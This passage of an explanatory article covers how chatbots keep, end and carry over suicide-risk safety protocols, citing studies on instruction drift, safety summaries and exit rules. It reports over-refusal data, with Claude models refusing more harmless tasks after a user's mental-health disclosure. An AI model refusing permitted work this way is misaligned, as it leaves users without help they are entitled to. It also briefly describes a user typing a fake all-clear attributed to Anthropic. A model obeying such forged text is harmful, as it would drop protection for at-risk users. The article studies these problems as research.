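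Detection was not noticeably worse in longer conversations. But only 47 of the 400 conversations in this part of the study had 19 or more turns, and the researchers kept only conversations that ended naturally in under 50 turns.

### What Sword Health did not test

The study gives no evidence on when to lift the protocol. The simulated patients ended each conversation once they considered their story complete, so they had little reason to stay for a long conversation about something unrelated. This kind of experiment can show that a model entered protective mode properly, and perhaps that it did not leave too early within a dozen turns, but it cannot show whether the model would ever leave.

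The effect on people whom the layer flags wrongly is also unknown. With a specificity of 0.85, the layer raised false alarms in about 20 of the 136 safe conversations. The psychologists rated escalation only where they had found risk, so the over-escalation figures exclude the safe conversations, where any escalation would have been too much. Every conversation that the layer classed as self-harm contained a risk of self-harm by the psychologists' labels, so all the false alarms in safe conversations concerned harm to others. But real users who joke about death, or talk about a crisis from years ago, might be harder to classify than simulated ones.

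The researchers also did not test repeated conversations. If a patient had opened a new chat to ask about the dog, the model would have had no record of the earlier one. Areias and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and that their results may not carry over to consumer chatbots, which have their own system prompts and safeguards.

Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, which sponsored the study, and the tenth has received an honorarium from the company. Outside psychologists provided the ratings and the conversations are public, which eases the concern about bias. However, other researchers cannot easily run the same layer on harder cases because the code has not been released.

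### Reminders in Claude's conversations

Anthropic also injects text into conversations. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a system prompt dated 9 November, tells the model that it may receive reminders or warnings "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". It names six, which concern images, cybersecurity, the system, ethics, intellectual property and long conversations. None of the names refers to suicide or self-harm. Claude's instructions on those subjects are in the system prompt from the first message.

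The long-conversation reminder most closely resembles Sword Health's protocol. Anthropic appends it to the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions in a long conversation, and Claude "follows it when relevant and continues normally otherwise". A conditional instruction like this can stay in place during the history lesson without requiring a safety question in every answer, but it relies on the model to judge when it is relevant.

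The reminder may not apply to every Claude model. Anthropic's *System Prompts* included it for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, but Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026), which has the same November date as the prompt for Opus 5, lists only the other five reminders. The published text is also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only the version of the core prompt that it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found that Claude could describe rules that were not in the published prompt.

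For some subjects, Anthropic does specify how Claude should behave for the rest of the conversation. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should not give precise diet or exercise guidance. After a refusal on child-safety grounds, it should treat all later requests with extreme caution. In the Claude Fable 5.1 prompt that Willison quotes, Claude keeps declining reworded requests for the same song lyrics. For suicide, the Opus 5 prompt requires only vigilance and "a consistent approach of care", which is sensible but much less definite.

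Under the same prompt, Claude should avoid asking safety assessment questions when it suspects a mental health crisis, and should express its concern and offer resources instead. But in the audit, which used no system prompt, the Claude models nearly always asked about safety when the user refused help. If the instruction works, people on the website should get far fewer such questions. Claude could presumably still ask why the dog now needs a new home, because that is a natural question about the request.

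The evidence on how reminders affect Claude's tone consists mostly of complaints. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald quotes an older version of the long-conversation reminder, which told Claude to skip praise, evaluate the user's theories critically and watch for signs of mania or psychosis. Users could read this text in Claude's visible reasoning. Fitzgerald describes Claude changing from a collaborator into a cold critic partway through a conversation, and quotes a user whose long chats all turned into discussions of the reminders. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary on LessWrong, also argues that the injections damage trust, based partly on Claude's own answers about them.

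Neither piece measures anything, and people who write about a reminder are likely to be the ones it annoyed. A model's comments on its instructions are also poor evidence of how they affect users. The complaint is still plausible, because being told to praise less and criticize more would make anyone sound colder. Under Sword Health's protocol, which includes an instruction to be warm, rapport ratings did not clearly fall. The wording of the injected text may therefore matter more than whether text is injected at all. Fitzgerald wants such mechanisms to be invisible, but hiding them would conceal only the reason for a change in tone. A user who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts would still notice if the chatbot turned formal, and might conclude that the disclosure was a mistake.

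### How an instruction loses its effect

Anthropic says it uses the long-conversation reminder because Claude may need help to keep its instructions, and several studies have measured this problem in other models. A language model weighs all the earlier text when it chooses each new word, a process called attention. As the conversation grows, an early instruction competes with more text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds and suggested fading attention as a cause. They tested LLaMA-2-70B, which is now an old model.

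*DIAL* (2026) found the same decline when it tested whether a model keeps working a given concept into its answers over ten unrelated requests. It specified the concept once, either in the first message or by adjusting the model's internal activity directly. By the tenth turn the two methods scored 0.14 and 0.20, against 0.16 for a model with no instruction.

*SEQUOR* (2026) tracked models for 50 turns and found that they followed constraints less and less, even when given only one. When the researchers added or replaced constraints at random points, performance fell by an average of 27% from the first turn to the last. Each replacement produced a sharp recovery, but the decline afterwards was often steeper than the one after the first turn. If the same is true of safety protocols, an injection during a crisis will work well at first and then need repeating.

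Asking a model whether it remembers a safety instruction is a poor way to check whether it will follow it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) distinguishes recall from compliance, because a model can state a constraint correctly and still break it in its reply. A chatbot could confirm that the user had mentioned suicide and still write a cheerful advertisement for the dog. The same paper cites evidence that models are worse at using information in the middle of a long input than at its beginning or end. An injected protocol starts at the end, next to the newest message, and moves towards the middle as the conversation continues.

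The harm from a fading instruction depends on how the model behaves without it. In Sword Health's test, GPT-5-chat alone handled 63% of risky conversations properly and Qwen3.5-27B only 28%, so losing the instruction would leave the Qwen user much worse off. Drift may also be greatest with vulnerable users, for whom it matters most. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites research that found models moving away from their usual assistant character particularly in conversations with these users.

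These benchmarks mostly test everyday constraints, which the model has no other reason to follow. A model may follow a safety protocol for longer, because developers have also trained it to behave that way and the user's own disclosure in the text supports the protocol. However, the benchmark users were not trying to change the subject.

### How an instruction outlasts its purpose

The protocol can also affect replies for too long. If the software leaves it in the conversation's history, the model rereads it before every later reply, with no indication of when it stops applying. An instruction to acknowledge the disclosure and express concern made sense at ten in the evening, but the next morning it may still push the model to express concern before explaining how to descale a kettle. State tracking increases this risk if it keeps renewing the guidance, because the renewal prevents the fading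 that would otherwise have ended protective mode.

Deleting the protocol does not fully solve this, because the replies the model wrote under it remain in the conversation. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversations, found that models followed instructions as well or better when the user's recordings were longer. The researchers attribute this to the earlier replies in the test, which already obeyed the instructions and so gave the model examples to imitate. Careful, slightly formal replies after a disclosure could act as examples in the same way, which fits the pull towards consistency that Anthropic reported. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that a system also comes to rely increasingly on its own earlier inferences about the user, but the argument is conceptual and not backed by measurements.

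The models in *DIAL* drifted even though their early replies also stayed in the text, so imitation is not always strong. The difference may be that the replies in *Audio MultiChallenge* had been checked and all followed the instruction, whereas the *DIAL* models had only their own imperfect replies to copy, so small lapses could lead to larger ones. If so, caution would last while the user keeps talking about the crisis and each careful reply supports the next, and would fade after a few plain answers about castles. When protective mode ends would then depend on the topic, as it seemed to for several models in the audit.

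A developer could instead keep the record of the disclosure in the software and add safety instructions only to the current input, without saving them in the conversation history. The software could then change the instructions as the situation changes, from a full crisis protocol to a short note that the user mentioned suicide earlier and that the model should ask a question about any related request. The model's earlier cautious replies would remain in the history, so it might also need an explicit instruction to be less cautious.

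Claude's reminders are a poor way to tell it that a safety intervention is over. Anthropic promises never to send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions, and tells Claude to be wary of tagged text in the user's message that pushes against its values. This precaution is necessary because a user who wants the safety questions to stop could type a fake all-clear and attribute it to Anthropic. A genuine all-clear would have to reach the model through a part of the input where users cannot write.

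## Carrying a warning into later conversations

A safety protocol that software injects into one conversation has no effect in the next. If the user closes the chat about castles and asks about the dog in a new one, the model receives only its system prompt and a question about a pet. A cheerful advertisement is a reasonable reply to that input. People often start new chats for reasons unrelated to their safety, so protective mode can easily end by accident.

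With the invented figures used earlier, the request about the dog implies a 71% chance of acute risk if the user recently made a disclosure, but only 1.5% if the user is unknown. When a new chat starts without the earlier disclosure, the chatbot sees the first user as unknown. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) makes a similar point about medical questions. Because the same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another, it scores replies a second time against a profile built from the user's earlier conversations.

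Many chatbots already have some memory. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the system saves facts about the user as short pieces of text and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. This lets a chatbot remember that someone is vegetarian, but it is an unreliable way to carry a warning. In Common Sense Media's test, Claude's memory features did not reliably keep it cautious in a new chat.

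### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT can use safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier risk, in later conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes, which are separate from the general memory that personalises replies. ChatGPT should use one only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, which for now means suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to the notes, for example by withholding details or suggesting something safer.

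For the user in the example, a hypothetical note might read "disclosed suicidal thoughts on Tuesday evening, mentioned no plan, declined a helpline." With that note, ChatGPT could ask why the dog needs a new home.

OpenAI did not explain how the system decides that a note is relevant. The note might always be in the model's input, with the model trained to ignore it most of the time, or separate software might add it only when a request looks risky. The second design would probably fail in the dog example, because the request looks risky only when read with the note.

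OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time" but did not specify how long in its announcement, and it does not seem to have done so since. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier context might matter and how long the model should consider that context. This last period, which is also unpublished, could be shorter than the time OpenAI stores the note.

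According to OpenAI's help page on consumer data, the company may keep a copy of a temporary chat, which doesn't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The same limit on safety summaries would be short compared with the months of raised risk that follow a suicidal crisis. But an old note should count for less than a new one. If the user's risk had fallen from 20% to 2% by the time they asked about the dog, the request would raise it to about 17% instead of 71%. That would still justify a friendly question, but not a crisis protocol.

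### What the test results leave out

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations that imitated high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. It reported only how much that rate improved. The last two columns of the table show the highest the rate could have been before the update, given that no rate can exceed 100%.

| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible earlier rate, if the improvement is relative | Highest possible earlier rate, if it is in percentage points |
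|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, one long conversation | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Suicide and self-harm, several conversations | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Harm to others, several conversations | 52% | 66% | 48% |

The results for tests across several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI did not specify whether the improvements were relative or in percentage points. If the pass rate started at 20%, a relative improvement of 50% would raise it to 30%, which would still be poor, while an improvement of 50 percentage points would raise it to 70%. Either way, ChatGPT had previously failed at least 28% of the self-harm tests that ran across several conversations. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use was presumably lower.

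The figures also don't separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the new training. A fairer test would run the same trained model on the same conversations with and without the notes.

OpenAI also had the summaries themselves scored in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI did not publish the distribution of scores, so the factuality average could mean that about two thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest 5, in which case the errors are minor. It could also mean that about five in six were perfect and one in six got the lowest possible score, which would be an alarming error rate for summaries about whether someone is suicidal.

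In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without safety summaries. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI did not report separate results for people who once had a crisis and now want help with an ordinary task such as a spreadsheet. They are the users most likely to notice a difference.

### Advice after a remembered crisis

In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested what an assistant does with a memory of a crisis over many later conversations. They built simulated users from chat histories that 22 people had donated for research, then varied each user's tone and health knowledge to produce 1,584 personas. Each persona had 60 conversations with Google's open model Gemma 4-31B, which could store dated facts about the user and read them later.

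In two versions of the simulation, the researchers inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety after 30 conversations. The user never mentioned the crisis again in one version and returned to it one to three times in the other. A third version had no crisis. The researchers ran 14,256 simulations across the three versions and three types of crisis.

The researchers then compared the assistant's advice with the user's state. Advice came too early if, for example, the assistant urged long-term plans on someone who was still struggling to calm down. It came too late if the assistant was still offering ways to calm down when the user was ready for next steps. (Both concern the kind of advice, so "too early" here differs from a premature return to the ordinary persona.)

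When the user never mentioned the crisis again and the assistant had only its memory to go on, about 21% of its advice came too early. This fell to 15% when the user brought the crisis up again. Among users who were ready for next steps after a suicidal crisis, 26% of the advice was late if they never returned to the subject and 21% if they did, but this difference could be due to chance.

Some of the late advice may have little to do with the crisis. Min and colleagues compared conversations about a crisis with calm stretches of the same simulation. Advice was late in 20% of cases after suicidal thoughts and in 17% during the calm stretches, a difference that could again be chance. The difference was clear after an anxiety crisis, at 26% against 12%. The simulations therefore give some support to the worry that an assistant will keep treating a recovered person as a patient, but mainly after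 an anxiety crisis.

The assistant also left out support that clinicians expected in 59% of the scored sessions where the user did not return to a suicidal crisis. Across all the crises, the most common omissions were following up with the user and planning next steps. That standard is demanding, because a user who never mentions the crisis again may not want anyone to follow up. Min and colleagues ask whether check-ins would reduce the risk of relapse or remind people of something they would rather leave alone, but they cannot answer this with simulated users.

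### When a disclosure affects an unrelated request

A note may also change replies that have nothing to do with safety. In the most direct experiment, *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested eight models on 176 harmless tasks that they had to carry out with software tools. Each model did the tasks three times: first with only the task, then with a short biography before it in which the user mentioned an office job, films and occasional travel, and finally with the same biography plus a closing sentence, "I have a mental health condition."

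The table shows how often five of the models refused the harmless tasks.

| Model | Task only | With biography | With biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the biography alone added 18 refusals, and the extra sentence came with 14 more. Much of the change therefore came from giving the model any personal information. After a correction for the number of models tested, the sentence's own effect on refusals was not statistically reliable for any of them.

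The disclosure may still have had an effect. All eight models did slightly worse on the tasks with the extra sentence than with the biography alone, by 0.7 to 6.2 percentage points. None of these drops was reliable on its own, but it is suspicious that all eight results moved in the same direction.

The tasks are a poor match for everyday requests. Yildirim took them from a benchmark that pairs each harmful task with a harmless counterpart, which probably explains why Claude Opus 4.5 refused more than a quarter of them even without a biography. The models are about a year old. Yildirim also placed a general statement about a mental health condition directly before the request, which differs from giving the model a dated note with instructions to use it sparingly.

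A disclosure can also change advice without causing a refusal. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) examines this for autism, which is not a mental illness but attracts similar assumptions. The study collected 345,000 responses from six older models asked for advice on everyday choices, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models more often recommended avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships. Of 11 autistic people interviewed for the study, some found such advice affirming and others found it infantilizing.

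If a safety summary had the same effect, a chatbot might gently suggest that a user who had recovered skip the party. That could do real harm, since loneliness is part of the problem for many people who have been suicidal, and the user would have no way of knowing that the summary had influenced the advice. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) also found that models tended to treat ordinary difficulties as symptoms of mental illness, though less so when they were not told to act as therapists.

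### Choosing when a memory is relevant

The obvious remedy is to use a memory only when it is relevant, as OpenAI intends. *PersistBench* tested how well 18 models do this with ordinary memories. In 200 cases, the memories included facts from other parts of the user's life that the model did not need to answer the request. A model failed a case if such a fact inappropriately influenced at least one of three replies. The median failure rate was 53%, but rates varied widely, from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that models would get wrong, so failures in ordinary use should be rarer.

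The researchers also tried filtering the memories before they reached the model. One filter dropped memories whose meaning was not similar enough to that of the request. At its strictest, it cut average leakage from 50% to zero, but in a separate set of cases where the model needed a memory to answer well, failures rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model chose the memories instead, those failures rose less, from 19% to 27%, but leakage fell only to 31%.

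A filter that relies on surface similarity would be a bad choice for safety summaries. A request to rehome a dog has almost nothing in common on the surface with a note about suicidal thoughts, so the filter would drop the note when it matters. The system needs to reason about why the two might be connected, and to recognise that a question about castles has no such connection, however recent the note is.

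### Notes that are wrong or out of date

A note can be wrong from the start. The user may have been writing a novel, asking on behalf of a friend or sharing an account with someone else. Such errors could be common. In the earlier example, the classifier's false alarms far outnumbered its correct ones, so a system that wrote a note after every alarm would write mostly wrong notes. OpenAI's safety model presumably filters out many false alarms, but the company has not published how many remain.

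An outdated note can mislead in either direction. *MemEvoBench* (2026) calls treating an early, tentative impression as a settled diagnosis "Historical Label Fixation". In its example, a user with a record of anxiety now sleeps little without feeling tired, talks very fast and then crashes. The assistant keeps recommending the same coping strategies, although the new symptoms should be assessed afresh. The benchmark also describes an assistant that cites its own past reassurance to play down worsening symptoms. Similarly, a note that a user was "safe by the end of the conversation" could make the request about the dog look more innocent than it is.

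Warnings carried into later conversations are better written as events and dates than as judgements, because a judgement can go out of date. "Disclosed suicidal thoughts on 3 May" is still true in August, when "suicidal" may not be. A date also lets the model give the warning less weight as time passes.

### Whether users should see the notes

OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether users can see, correct or delete their safety summaries. The main reason to let them is accuracy, because the user is often the only person who can tell that a note is wrong. For example, in *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot that used wearable data to help people manage stress, the chatbot linked a rise in one participant's activity to stress, and the participant explained that they had been travelling. The study recommends that chatbots present such data as questions, let the person's own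 account override the data, and let users see and delete what the system remembers.

A chatbot that mentions what it remembers also gives the user a chance to object. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), more than a third of the replies that drew on memory repeated a detail from an earlier session, which the user could then confirm, correct or decline to discuss. The drawback is that the repeated details also led users to disclose more. But if ChatGPT uses a safety summary without mentioning it, the user may notice only that its replies have become oddly careful.

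There are serious arguments against letting users see and delete these notes. Someone planning suicide could delete the note just before asking the question it was meant to help ChatGPT handle. A partner or parent who picks up the user's phone could read the note, and people who know that ChatGPT keeps such notes may disclose less. The objection is stronger for harm to others, because a person planning violence could use the notes to learn what the system had detected.

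However, keeping the note secret can also make users disclose less. The people surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues ranked honesty above warmth in a chatbot. A user who discovers by accident that ChatGPT has been keeping a note about their crisis may well stop confiding in it.

The law gives users some protection, at least in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats mental health information as a special category, which companies may process only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent. It also gives people the right to see their data, correct errors and, with exceptions, demand deletion. A safety summary about an identifiable user would very probably fall under these rules. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than necessary, as ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, points out. OpenAI therefore needs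 a reason for whatever retention period it sets.

American protection is patchier. The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, so it generally doesn't apply to what people type into a consumer chatbot. California requires companies to state in their privacy policies how long they keep personal information, according to ConductAtlas, but a company can give the criteria it uses to decide instead of a number of days.

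A court can also override a company's retention promise, so the only way for a company to be sure it won't have to keep a note is not to write it. OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands* explains that, during its lawsuit with The New York Times, the company had to keep consumer ChatGPT content under a court order it was fighting.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a test with business customers in which OpenAI receives a narrow signal of possible misuse without seeing the underlying prompts. A safety summary could similarly store only a date and a severity level. That would be less embarrassing if it leaked, but it would also give the model less information for deciding whether the dog matters.

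Under HIPAA, patients can normally read their records, but a clinician may withhold one if access is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety, and the patient can ask for a review. A chatbot company could adopt a similar compromise for notes about self-harm by letting users see and correct them by default. If a user asked to delete a recent note, ChatGPT could first ask how they were doing and then delete it after a day or two. The delay would keep the note in place for the hours a suicidal spell usually lasts, and a user who had recovered would lose very little by waiting.

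## Detecting relapse and deciding when to leave protective mode

A chatbot with a record of an earlier crisis still has to judge how much danger the user is in now. It must infer this from messages, most of them about something else, while the danger rises and falls from hour to hour. Statisticians treat this kind of problem as estimating a hidden state. A short calculation shows why a chatbot should react to weaker signs after a disclosure than before one, and why a calm conversation is less reassuring than it looks.

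### What a flag means before and after a disclosure

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest to apply using odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A 50% risk is odds of 1, and a 20% risk is odds of 0.25.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears among people at risk divided by how often it appears among everyone else. For a classifier's flag, that is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate (1 minus the specificity). The safety layer that Areias and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85 over whole conversations, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.92 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.1.

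| | Any user in an ordinary week | A user who recently disclosed suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before the flag | 0.15% | 50% |
| Odds before the flag | 0.0015 | 1 |
| Odds after the flag | 0.0092 | 6.1 |
| Risk after the flag | 0.9% | 86% |

The inputs are illustrative. The error rates come from simulated conversations, the 0.15% is OpenAI's weekly figure, and the 50% is invented. But the contrast would remain even if any of them changed quite a lot.

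The case for lowering the alarm threshold after an intervention is that the user's risk is already higher, so it takes less evidence to justify a question. Suppose a company decides that missing a relapse is nine times as bad as asking an unnecessary question. It should then ask whenever the risk is above 10%, the level at which asking and not asking have the same expected harm. If the risk starts at 0.15%, reaching 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 74, which is close to an explicit statement. If the user made a disclosure last week and the risk is now 5%, a ratio of 2.1 is enough to reach the same 10%, and a fairly vague remark could supply that.

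Sword Health's classifier reads the whole conversation, so it might flag a message about castles because of something the user disclosed an hour earlier. A system that raises its starting risk estimate because of the disclosure, then raises it again because of that flag, counts the same evidence twice. Developers could avoid this by having the classifier read only what is new while the software keeps the running estimate. They could also measure the classifier's error rates separately on conversations that already contain a disclosure. Areias and colleagues want future systems to treat each turn's flag as an input to a continuing assessment, not as a conclusion.

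### Why quiet messages mislead

Suppose the system estimates the risk at 80% just after the disclosure, and the user then sends five messages that the classifier does not flag. The same layer had a sensitivity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.96 for individual turns, so an unflagged message has a likelihood ratio of 0.43 ÷ 0.96, or 0.45. Five such messages reduce the estimated risk to about 7%, which is below the 10% threshold.

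That result assumes the messages are independent, meaning that the user decides anew each time whether to mention suicide. But a user who has asked to talk about something else made that decision once, so a later question about moats is nearly as likely from someone in danger as from someone who is safe. If, again for illustration, a message has a 95% chance of not mentioning suicide when the user is at risk and a 99% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 0.96, and five such messages barely change the estimate.

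| Unflagged messages | Risk if each message is independent evidence | Risk if the user has changed the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 64% | 79% |
| 3 | 26% | 78% |
| 5 | 7% | 76% |
| 20 | practically 0% | 64% |

On the second set of assumptions, it would take 87 messages about castles to bring the estimated risk below 10%. Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that every such message lowers the risk a little. If half of the people who remain at risk have resolved to say nothing more about it, and their messages look exactly like those of people who are safe, the estimate can't fall below 67%. This is true however many quiet messages arrive, because they rule out only the at-risk people who would have spoken.

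Elapsed time is better evidence that the risk has fallen than a user's silence about suicide, because a spell of strong suicidal thinking usually passes within hours, whatever the person is talking about. The risk estimate can account for this with a hidden Markov model, which includes an hourly chance that a spell ends and another that a new one begins. With invented chances of 50% and 5%, a risk of 80% falls to 41% after one hour, 23% after two and 16% after three, even if the messages provide no new evidence. It then levels off at about 9% because new spells keep starting. That level is still about 60 times the rate among all users, and it should decline slowly over the following months.

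Not everyone follows that curve. Min and colleagues included simulated users with stalled recovery, who showed strong distress and then disengaged. The assistant most often gave advice too early with these users. A user who disengages after distress looks much like one who feels better and has moved on.

### Signs scattered across a conversation

A relapse may also appear in small remarks, none of which would be worrying alone. Suppose a user mentions five things over an evening, such as poor sleep and a missed meal, and each is three times as common among people at risk as among others. One such remark raises the probability that an ordinary user is at risk from 0.15% to 0.45%, and all five raise it to 27%. A classifier that scores each message separately would never raise an alarm. The 27% is too high, because poor sleep and poor appetite tend to occur together and so are not independent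 evidence, but the remarks are clearly stronger evidence together than separately.

Some warning signs can be understood only from what the user said earlier. *Beyond Simulations* describes a user who explained a private code to Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. Symbols stood for things like self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the separate classifier did not trigger, but the chat model recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

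In November 2026, Peart and colleagues reported the most careful test so far of whether models combine signs scattered across a conversation. They worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write a 21-message conversation in which a young person asks for everyday help, such as replying to a friend or cooking with what is in the cupboard. They made nine scenarios by adding five cues that suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse at one of three strengths. A mild depression cue was "sorry slow, not sleeping well". The cues either all came in the last message or were spread out, one every fifth message, ending with message 21.

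Two of the support workers decided what response they would expect in each scenario, ranging from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. When the two disagreed, the researchers used the lower standard. They ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models and graded the reply to message 21.

| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues scattered | At least suggested support, cues together | At least suggested support, cues scattered |
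|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |

The standard was demanding because the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. GPT-5.5 suggested support in 71% of the conversations with scattered cues but met the standard in only 3%. The demanding standard explains some of the low scores, but not why scores dropped when the cues were scattered, because scattering them changed only one support worker's expectations, in one scenario. Grok 4.3 ignored the user's distress in 57% of the conversations with scattered cues, compared with 1% when the cues came together.

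The scattered condition may be slightly harsher than it looks, because a model that raised its concern at message 11, got no answer from the scripted user and did not raise it again would get no credit for it at message 21. The grader was also a Claude model, although it agreed closely with a human rater on a sample of 80 replies. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning and used no system prompt, so the consumer products may do better.

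None of the cues mentioned suicide, and there was no earlier crisis, so the study measures first detection, not relapse. An earlier disclosure might make a model more likely to detect later warning signs, or the model might fail to connect them to it. In a closer test cited by Peart and colleagues, Kalinich and colleagues inserted statements with or without suicidal thoughts after 0 to 200 turns of real therapy transcripts. Models flagged the suicidal thoughts less reliably the later they appeared. If that holds for consumer chatbots, a relapse late in a long conversation is harder for the model to detect than the first disclosure was.

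### Escalation and recovery in the chatbot's replies

Two other studies measure how the chatbot behaves from turn to turn. They do not measure how much danger the user is in, so they are not studies of relapse.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and try to provoke bad replies from nine chatbots. Another model scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The 810 conversations fell into four patterns. In some, the chatbot stayed safe throughout. In others, its replies got steadily worse, or turned bad after the first turn and stayed bad. In the rest, the replies got worse and then improved, which the researchers call recovery. Recovery here refers to the chatbot's behavior, so a simulated user could be just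 as distressed at the end of such a conversation as in the middle.

The researchers also went back to the first seriously concerning reply in each of 482 conversations, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was safer too, and an average difference of 0.41 points on a ten-point scale was still detectable over five further turns, with no clear sign of fading. The effect is modest, but it fits the pull towards consistency described earlier, so the first reply to a sign of relapse may affect how safe the later ones are.

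Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, 2026) looked for eight worrying habits in chatbot replies, such as claiming to have emotions or asking the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake. In 705 real conversations from a study of delusions, a habit that appeared in one reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely to appear in the next as in the average reply across all conversations. This doesn't mean that one reply caused the next. The figures would also be high if a few conversations were bad throughout and the others were fine.

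Akpinar and colleagues warn against treating a detection as evidence of harm to any user or using it to judge a user. Still, a company could use such a detector to catch a chatbot leaving protective mode too early. Software can detect from the chatbot's reply alone that it is much too breezy for someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts an hour ago, but not whether that person has relapsed.

### Exit rules applied to the example

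We can compare exit rules by keeping the earlier timing, with the disclosure at 10 p.m. and the mention of the dog at 11 p.m., and adding twenty messages about castles in between.

| Exit rule | During the history lesson | When the dog comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Reset with each message | Ordinary from the first question | Ordinary, unless the request triggers an alarm alone |
| Five turns | Cautious for about five messages, then ordinary | Ordinary |
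| Two hours | Cautious throughout | Cautious, but ordinary if the user waits until after midnight |
| Enter at 50% risk, leave at 10% | Cautious throughout | Cautious, with the estimate rising sharply |
| Check-in before leaving | Depends on the user's answer | Depends on the user's answer |

Resetting with each message is the weakest rule. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) includes a conversation between a companion chatbot and a simulated user in serious danger. A content filter intervened at turn 18, but the conversation went on as before at turn 19, and the chatbot never offered a crisis resource.

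Ash, a real product, uses the five-turn rule. When its classifier confirms a risk, the system enters a "risk mitigation mode" and monitors the chatbot's output more closely for five turns or until the session ends, whichever comes first. The rule is easy to build and explain, but five turns can pass in three minutes, and reaching the fifth doesn't necessarily mean the user is safer. *Beyond Simulations* does not test the rule. Its benchmarks ran with the mode switched off, and its audit of real conversations checked whether users received crisis resources, not what happened afterwards.

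A fixed time limit fits the clinical evidence better than a message count, because spells of suicidal thinking are measured in hours rather than messages. But with a two-hour limit, a question about the dog gets a careful answer just before the limit expires and a cheerful one just after, though the user's risk has hardly changed. A one-day limit covers the whole night, but if the caution includes safety questions, the chatbot will also add them to every answer about castles until the following evening.

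Using separate thresholds to enter and leave protective mode works like a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 to avoid switching constantly. With a single threshold at 50%, a user whose estimated risk hovered around it would get the same abrupt changes of tone as under per-message routing. In the example, the estimated risk falls from 80% to about 41% after an hour, still well above the 10% threshold for leaving. If the user then asks to rehome a pet, which the earlier example assumes is ten times as common among people at risk, the estimate rises to 87%.

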